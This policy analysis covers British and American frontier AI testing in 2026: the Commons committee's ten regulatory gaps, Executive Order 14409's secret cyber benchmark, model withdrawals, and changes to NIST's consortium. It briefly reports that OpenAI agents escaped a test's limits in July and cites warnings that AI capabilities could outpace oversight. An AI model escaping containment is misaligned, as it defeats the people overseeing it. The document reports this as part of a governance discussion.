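Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has eleven members from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Currently, the developer decides in such disagreements.

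Another parliamentary inquiry had reached a related conclusion in September. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) was mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the overall response, and that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems.

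The business committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and made recommendations on each. The table gives an example of each gap, mostly from 2026.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" risk that it applies to its own models |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute |
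| No independent verification of safety claims | Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, according to Byrne |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July |
| No required safety evidence before release | A developer can launch a model in Britain without showing the government its test results |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Britain learns of an escape when the developer or the victim discloses it |
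| No power to restrict or halt deployment | The institute can warn ministers about a model but cannot stop its release |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which nobody can now recall |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Developers pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | MPs relied on former employees to learn about safety concerns inside two companies |

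Four of the recommendations directly affect the institute's work, and each is much weaker without the others. Statutory access would let testers examine a model even if its developer objected, but the government could act on a serious finding only if it also had the power to stop deployment. Independent verification would cover claims that testers cannot check in a few days, such as a company's account of how it monitors its own systems. Officials would learn from incident reports about failures that everyone's tests had missed.

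The committee does not think new rules of this kind would be enough. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm improves on a list of required tests because a developer could not satisfy it by passing outdated tests. However, somebody must decide what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The committee thinks the government should make these decisions, accountable to Parliament and with advice from researchers.

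### Why a separate regulator

A body with these powers would be a regulator, which the UK institute is not. According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute's July proposal would give such powers to a dedicated regulator, which could compel access to models for testing and intervene when it identified harm.

The premises of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee support the same separation. The committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to hire talented people, and wants to protect both. Companies would probably tell their testers less if those testers could fine them. The committee also wants elected ministers to answer for decisions about acceptable risk, whereas the institute's researchers are there to establish the facts. Someone who has to defend a decision to ban or allow a model may find it harder to admit later that the tests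 were wrong.

British aviation divides its work in this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and can ground them. Pilots and engineers have less reason to hide a mistake from an investigator who cannot punish them.

The separation would be harder to maintain for AI. An accident investigator usually arrives after the event, but the institute tests models before release, when its findings could stop a launch. If the regulator acted on those findings, companies would soon treat the institute as part of the regulator. A regulator that had to produce its own findings would need its own testers, and would have to recruit them from the small pool of people the institute and the companies already compete to hire.

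### The institute's warning and the government's reply

On 29 November the institute's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read out parts of their letter at a parliamentary hearing the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), current safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

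The passages Burnham read are about the danger, not the institute's powers, but they affect how much the proposals could achieve. If much of the risk arises while a company uses one model to build another, a check just before release comes late. The committee's recommendations on training and internal use would then matter more than early access, which has received most of the attention. The directors' doubts about safety methods apply to every proposal. Even a regulator that could get every model it asked for and stop any of them would lack a test that could show a very capable system to be safe, and would have to decide without one whether to allow it.

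Burnham answered with four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, who might work inside the companies, should check how well developers manage the risks. And governments should aim for the benefits of AI while reducing its dangers. Byrne replied that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

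Burnham's proposals match the committee's recommendations on incidents and verification well, but he offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain will hold the group's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an official summary from the Prime Minister's Office, also reports that he called on nations to come together. Britain could pass a law on model access without waiting for an international agreement.

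The government had not committed itself all year. In April Narayan told Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, such as in a hospital or a bank. This approach does little about damage a model causes inside the company that built it, before anyone else has used it. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

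On 23 September, a day before the White House request became public, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, senior officials admitted to Byrne's committee that the government had still not decided how or when to act. The government normally has two months to answer a select committee's report, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

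### Would a British power have helped in September?

A statutory power to obtain models would have been of limited use against the loss of early access that made it look urgent, because the companies and the government that intervened were American. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction.

Parliament can pass laws about what foreign companies do, but Britain can enforce them only against companies with a presence in the country, such as an office, staff or sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have all three, so the result would have depended on what the law required.

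| What British law might have required | Effect on Mythos 5.1 | Effect on Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| A British test before sale in Britain | None, because Anthropic offered it only to US organisations | A later launch in Britain, after both governments had tested the models |
| A British test before release anywhere | Anthropic would have had to delay an American launch or break British law | The companies would have had to delay their launches everywhere or break British law |
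| Incident reports and the company's own test results | Some warning of the dangers, without the model | The same |

A rule that models must be tested before they are sold in Britain is the easiest to defend. Countries already have similar rules for medicines and cars. It would not have conflicted with the White House request, which concerned the order of testing, because the American agencies could have tested first and the institute second. British customers would have had to wait, and if the wait had been long, businesses would have pressed ministers to waive the test. The rule would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, the model it most needed to see.

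A rule covering releases anywhere in the world would have formally applied to Mythos 5.1. But Britain would have been telling an American company when it could supply American customers, during a dispute with the US government. If the US government had then turned its request into an order, Anthropic would have had to break one country's law. It would almost certainly have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters and most of its staff. Britain could have fined the company or barred it from the British market, but it still would not have had the model.

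A better argument for the power is that it would have made the White House's September request easier for companies to refuse. They could have cited a legal duty to the UK, whereas under the voluntary arrangement they could say only that agreeing would disappoint a partner. An administration that wanted to avoid a public quarrel might then have settled for testing first and quickly. This is speculative, and the administration might just as well have issued an order.

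The reversal complicates the case for a new law, because the US government changed its position within weeks even though Britain had no power to compel anybody. The public record doesn't show whether British diplomacy, the companies or some American calculation caused the change, so it is a poor guide to what would happen next time.

British law would have most effect on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Yet DeepMind seems to be the company that least needs to be compelled, since it already shares its models with the institute and the reports of the White House request mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

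### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

The institute now receives things that would be hard to write into law, such as OpenAI's special versions of models and Google DeepMind's research ideas. A company under a legal duty may send only the model the statute describes, wait until the last permitted day, and involve lawyers in every exchange. It may also stop volunteering its own doubts, which are often the best guide to where testers should look.

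This is a real drawback, but companies have other reasons to cooperate. The institute's help in finding faults would be as valuable to them under a law as it is now. Some companies also say they want governments to do more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, in the same month that his company's new model did not reach the institute. Burnham told MPs that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. But it is easier to want intervention in general than to accept a particular rule, and after the October hearing Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over what the rules should be.

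Legal powers might improve the institute's relationship with developers in one respect. If the law guaranteed minimum access, the institute could publish a damaging report and still expect to receive the next model. The law could require developers to provide only a working copy a fixed number of days before sale in Britain, their own safety results, and prompt reports of incidents. Special versions and joint research could stay voluntary. The separate regulator would enforce the requirements, so the institute's staff would not have to threaten the people they work with.

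Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms grow and lead research on problems such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They also think it could act as an honest broker between countries, because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This would give the institute useful work during the next interruption in access, but ministers would still want to know what unreleased models can do, and the institute would be unable to find out.

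An agreement with the US government would address the events of September more directly than any British statute. It could let the two countries' institutes test a model at the same time, or limit how long American tests can delay British ones. The committee has begun to collect evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency. Such a convention would take years to negotiate, and a government could still break it, but it would at least bind the US government, which stopped the models from reaching the British institute.

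## The US centre's company agreements and the unpublished testing framework of 2026

Like the UK institute, the US centre gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with companies. During 2026 the White House set up a second process for the most capable models and kept its rules secret. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit a launch, so it is hard to tell how voluntary American testing still is.

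### The agreements with five companies

The centre announced its first research and testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the newer agreements in general terms. The centre can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the centre can test on classified systems. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they comment on the work through TRAINS, a group of government experts on AI and national security. By the time of the announcement,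 the centre had completed evaluations of some advanced models that companies had not yet released.

The announcement gives no duration, no minimum time for testing and no rule on who may publish the results. It lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims, which suggests that companies have no duty to fix what testers find. In these respects the American terms are about as loose as the British ones. Another aim is to inform the government about international competition in AI, which has little to do with model safety.

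Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had also named the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that week that such voluntary testing was enough. It backed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, which would need no new law, for companies to give the centre any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. The think tank also warned that a regulatory checkpoint would inevitably become "a tool of political power".

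### Executive Order 14409

The White House instead put the intelligence and security agencies in charge. On 2 June Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order instructs government agencies and cannot impose new duties on companies unless a statute allows it.

The order is mostly about computer security. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to create a process with these steps:

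1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyber-attacks. They also choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A company that is developing a powerful model can ask the government whether it counts.
3. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
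4. The company and the government together select these partners, which get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners. The public launch may come later, and the order sets no date for it. A company can offer fewer days or none, because the framework is voluntary. The same section says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

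The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have leading roles. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and belongs to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. CISA helps protect civilian networks.

| Decision | Who makes it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| How the tests and the framework work | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House's cyber and science advisers, and the commerce secretary through NIST's director |
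| Whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA | The White House's cyber and science advisers, and CISA |
| Which partners get early access | The company and the government together | Nobody specified |

The order does not mention the US centre, although a month earlier NIST had described it as industry's main contact. BGR notes that the May draft did not even include the commerce secretary among the people to consult. The order does not specify which agency runs the tests. The NSA is the obvious candidate for secret tests of hacking, but the centre may run some of them, since its agreements allow classified testing.

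### The withdrawal of two models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company that sells to anyone with an account cannot easily tell which customers are foreign.

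The department eased the restrictions on 26 June by clearing Mythos 5 for a few approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced the change publicly with the words "Bad news". By 8 July the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, who runs technology policy at the think tank.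 Stratfor reported that OpenAI did not want this kind of arrangement to become the long-term default.

People with quite different politics criticised how the government had acted. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the government's approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He thought officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, worried in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration mainly wanted to take down Anthropic. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk".

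The government may have had a good reason to act against Fable and Mythos. Conner accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But the government published no test results showing that these models were more dangerous than others on the market, so outsiders could not tell whether its actions were security measures or punishment.

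### A framework that only participants can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start to use it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. An official said the agencies had met their deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure how well models can attack computer systems.

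The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies they had invited, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House would give the details only to participants. Outsiders did not know which "trusted partners" would get models early, or whether a foreign government could be one. In September the White House gave Britain a partial answer when it asked for American tests to come first.

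The executive order makes the benchmark classified and does not require anyone to publish the rest of the framework, so the White House did not break the order by keeping the framework private. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. It is harder to justify withholding how long a review takes, what a company can do if it disagrees with the result, or how a bank or hospital becomes a trusted partner.

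Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. It also asked who was taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wants the government to test advanced models rigorously but does not trust the Trump administration to do it fairly in private.

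The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement in September but the government then declined to hand over the key documents. The government's letter of 30 October came with an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, described the index in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) and put the total at 60 pages.

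| What the government withheld | Pages | Date | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law and internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have a model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

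In the index, the first message about partners is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore clearing early users before they had finished writing the rules. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Companies seem to have sent in lists of customers and been told which of them could have the model.

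The only record the government offered on its legal authority was the draft order, which it wrote nine days before Trump signed the final version. An order that disclaims any licensing power is a weak legal basis for telling companies whom they may supply. The government may have a fuller legal analysis, but it did not list one.

Allen writes that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The index shows that officials approved which customers got early access to a model, but not that they decided when the public could use it. The evidence for government control over public launches comes mainly from the events of June and July.

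### The argument over licensing

Conner argues that the American system has become, in practice, a licensing system, in which a company needs the government's permission before it can sell a product. The government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access, and signals when the company can release it to the public. No law compels companies to cooperate, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic.

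Some support for this view comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It argues that a government with this much power over a company does not need to make a request compulsory.

The strongest argument against calling the framework a licensing system is legal. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would immediately block an attempt to run one. A company could therefore ignore the framework and release its model. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also describes the order as firmly rejecting an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves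 medicines. However, it notes that the secret benchmark would be a sound foundation for such an agency if Congress ever wanted one.

The timing also supports this side. Commerce used export controls, a separate legal power, seven weeks before the framework existed. Anthropic got its models back in 19 days, and OpenAI got clearance for a broad launch in 12. Both have since launched several major models. A company may also want a gradual release for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when it held back the first Mythos model in April, before the government had asked for anything.

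These points show that no legal licence exists, but not that companies are free to refuse. A court can help only a company that sues, and a lawsuit would usually last longer than the delay it challenged. The government also buys these companies' products and controls their exports, so winning in court could still be expensive. Altman's "Bad news" is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI would have launched openly if officials had not intervened.

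Conner is right about the summer of 2026, though "informal approval" is a more accurate term than "licensing". An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, ask why they were refused and appeal. In June AI companies had no public way to do any of these. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" made up of case-by-case interventions. The framework may have given companies clearer rights since August, but because it is unpublished, only people who have read it know whether it has.

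Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. In his article for the Center for American Progress, he proposes that Congress give the president a clear power to restrict one temporarily. The government would have to disclose any use of this power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. To show what could go wrong without such limits, he imagines an administration that secretly gives a powerful new model to its own party before an election and denies it to the opposition. This has not happened, but under the current arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

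### The companies' pact and the reporting of incidents

In late September Trump announced another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He called the pact "morally binding". The signatories promised to keep internal controls that make their technology behave as intended, and to fix problems promptly. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, who would check these controls and assess whether models "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

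TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no penalty for companies that break their promises. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and do not have to publish what the auditors find. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not name its members. The pact covers whether a company can control its own systems, which the framework seems to leave out. The framework's tests measure how well a model can hack when someone wants it to, so a company could pass that review and still let an agent escape by accident, as OpenAI did in July. But outsiders have little reason for confidence in an audit if the company chooses and pays the auditor and the report stays private.

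The administration went further on 9 October, when its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. A task force cannot create an enforceable duty by itself, so this requirement is enforceable only if an existing law supports it or Congress passes a new one. LawAI, a legal research institute, says that voluntary reports from companies have "proven insufficient". It wants mandatory reports, a power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use models internally. In the same month, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

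Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force also lacked CISA, although the June order had given the agency a leading role. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure, the organisations that early access is supposed to protect.

### The centre's move towards the White House

On 12 October a report appeared that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official mentioned problems with coordination, which is a reasonable motive,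 because people who understand the tests should be involved when officials make decisions about models.

By 8 November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader, although it had appointed a new director, Chris Fall, in the spring, and it had stopped publishing its research. NIST still issues draft guidance on how to run tests, such as its document on measuring uplift, but this guidance does not include the results of the centre's own tests.

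The White House side of the arrangement changed soon afterwards. On 20 November DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* that the president had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Cairncross. Jay Clayton, the administration's intelligence chief, will lead the office while she seeks Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). If the October plan still holds, officials from the measurement agency now answer partly to Clayton.

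### What secrecy does to a measurement body

NIST has influence because people who disagree can still accept its measurements. They trust NIST because it gains nothing when a particular product succeeds or fails, and other laboratories can repeat its published methods. The centre inherited some of that trust, but could lose it if its results inform private decisions about who may use a model. No public record shows whether, or how much, the centre's tests contributed to the decisions of June and July. This uncertainty is itself damaging, because companies and the public have to guess what role the tests played.

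Companies might respond by sharing less, as they might with a tester that could fine them. A developer might also try to keep a model's measured hacking ability just below the threshold, if crossing it could delay a launch or reduce the number of approved customers. The testers would then learn less about the models that worry them most.

Everyone else loses a way to check the government. A summary published after the episode would have answered many of the administration's critics if the centre had found that Fable 5 could do serious damage, or supported Thierer's suspicion if it had found the model no more dangerous than its rivals. The UK institute's Zero Energy report shows that a testing body can publish detailed results about a dangerous ability. Foreign experts may also hesitate to adopt American testing methods as international standards if they cannot see how the US government uses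 the results.

The centre was particularly useful because officials, companies, academics and other countries could all trust it. Secret measurements can still be accurate, and governments rely on them for weapons and encryption. Officials with security clearance may trust the centre more now that it works closely with the White House, but they already had the NSA for secret work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes changes to Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The paper recommends involving government-funded research centres that already do secret technical work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so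 they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

These centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department would choose them and already gives them contracts. They could catch a technical error by the NSA, but they would be in a weak position to object if officials used a sound result for political ends.

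The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The government could publish these criteria without revealing any test questions. A rural hospital could then find out what it must do to qualify, and a company could challenge the exclusion of a customer that met the criteria.

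## The US consortium and civil society's place in it

In February 2024, NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits, as a formal way to consult people outside government about AI testing. It gave civil society groups a chance to work alongside AI developers and government scientists. NIST has since changed the consortium's name, purpose and rules, and members can now say very little about it in public.

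### Who joined

The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Applicants had to describe what they would bring. NIST listed 17 kinds of expertise, including "AI fairness" and "socio-technical methodologies" (ways of studying a technology together with the people who use it). It chose members from complete applications, first come, first served. More than 600 organisations applied in the 75 days allowed, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and fewer than half that number had joined by the end of 2024.

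Most members signed a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a federal contract for joint research. It committed them to work with NIST staff and with each other. By law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and laboratory space under these agreements, but it cannot pay its partners.

NIST (2024) published the names of the first members. The list has 225 entries, one of them a duplicate. The table sorts the other 224 by type. The figures are approximate, because some organisations are hard to classify.

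| Type of member | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 | OpenAI, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer |
| Universities and their institutes | 38 | Carnegie Mellon, Stanford |
| Other non-profits, including research groups | 38 | METR, RAND Corporation |
| Rights, labour and community groups | 14 | National Fair Housing Alliance, UnidosUS |
| Trade associations | 12 | BSA, Bank Policy Institute |
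| Government bodies | 3 | California's Department of Technology |
| Hospital systems | 2 | Cleveland Clinic |

Companies and their trade associations made up almost 60% of the consortium's members. Civil society, broadly defined to include research groups, made up nearly a quarter, but groups that represent workers, minorities or the public made up only about 6%.

The companies wanted different things. Only a few build frontier models, and the rest included banks, a tractor maker and a seed company, which mostly buy AI from others. A bank may want tougher tests than the developer it buys from. The membership list also does not show who came to meetings or whose advice NIST took.

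### What members wanted and what they produced

The members' statements in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* are mostly polite praise, but some show what the organisation hoped to gain. Adobe looked forward to guidance on authenticating digital content, where it already led an industry project. Amazon wanted to help inform international standards. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wanted the science of evaluation to advance.

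Other members were more interested in who would benefit from AI. Benefits Data Trust hoped to make welfare programmes "more dignified and efficient". The head of AIandYou, a non-profit that teaches communities about AI, praised NIST's "commitment to inclusion". These aims are compatible with Adobe's and Amazon's, but they call for different work, because a standard for labelling images does little to help someone whose benefit claim a computer has wrongly rejected.

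In 2024 the consortium worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content such as faked images, evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and model safety and security. None was specifically about discrimination, although members could have raised it under risk management or evaluations.

Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. They also presented work on how to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and on how to protect models from deliberate misuse.

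It is hard to judge how useful this was, because outsiders cannot tell which members did the work or what NIST used. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, though NIST did publish a short account of the Maryland meeting.

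### What changed with the names in 2025

When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it would stop focusing on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation by AI. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, told UKTN (2025) that this was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that the government risked leaving decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

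The US consortium's terms changed before the institute's name did. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that by the end of March 2025 NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in model outputs. It now told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

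NIST's documents support this account. The current application page for organisations, updated in October 2026, lists 11 kinds of expertise. The three that Smith mentions are gone, and so are trustworthy AI, red-teaming, socio-technical methods and the study of how people work with AI. NIST has added security vulnerabilities and kept subjects such as economic analysis and workforce skills.

The list matters because applicants must still describe the expertise they offer. A fair-housing group clearly fit the 2023 list. Today the group could apply as an expert in governance or testing, but NIST no longer asks for its main expertise.

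The American institute went on testing models for dangerous abilities after it was renamed in June 2025, although its new name left out "safety". In May, officials had planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

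MacKenzie welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Testing did continue, and the centre later extended it to more companies. Groups concerned with discrimination had more to lose, because NIST now tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

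### The consortium since May 2026

At the end of 2024, NIST expected to take new applications within a year, but it did not invite them until 29 May 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the consortium would continue some earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote the use of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests little had been happening.

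The consortium now has six task groups:

- One drafts standards for testing AI, which NIST will submit to standards organisations.
- One develops tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- One identifies gaps in the science of evaluation.
- One writes templates for documenting data, models and tests.
- One, which NIST has restarted, covers chemical and biological security.
- One, called BENGAL, works with the research agency of the US intelligence services on the faults of language models.

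BENGAL, short for "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", still has bias in its name. But NIST says the group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, and aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Any benefit to a job applicant whom a model treats unfairly would be incidental.

The application page now gives the consortium's purpose as promoting the development of "super intelligence", but only because Trump ordered a change of vocabulary in September, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

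The new limits on what members can say are more important. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST gives members one approved statement about the consortium and tells them not to make any others, though they can share NIST's announcements. Members must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST before publication, and its public affairs office will "review and clear" them. NIST does not specify whether this applies to every article or only to those that mention the consortium.

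NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, and the approved statement makes clear that NIST does not endorse products. But a ban on claims of endorsement would have been enough. The rule NIST chose also prevents a civil rights group from telling the public that NIST ignored the group's advice.

### The dispute over narrow remits

Critics of the British and American changes think bodies that concentrate on weapons and hacking neglect harms people already suffer. The September 2026 report from the Joint Committee on Human Rights gives many examples. People use AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls. Other systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

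The committee credits the government with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security. It finds the law on other harms "patchy and confused", and says people often do not know when AI has affected their rights. It mainly proposes an AI bill and a new regulator, which would ban the most dangerous uses and punish organisations that damage people's rights.

Supporters of a narrow remit reply that a testing body cannot do everything. Summarising the study by Araujo and colleagues, Iyer (2024) notes in *From Safety to Innovation* that these institutes are not meant to be a "catch-all". The US centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Researchers who know how to test a model's hacking skills may also know little about employment law, and they might do both jobs badly if they took on both.

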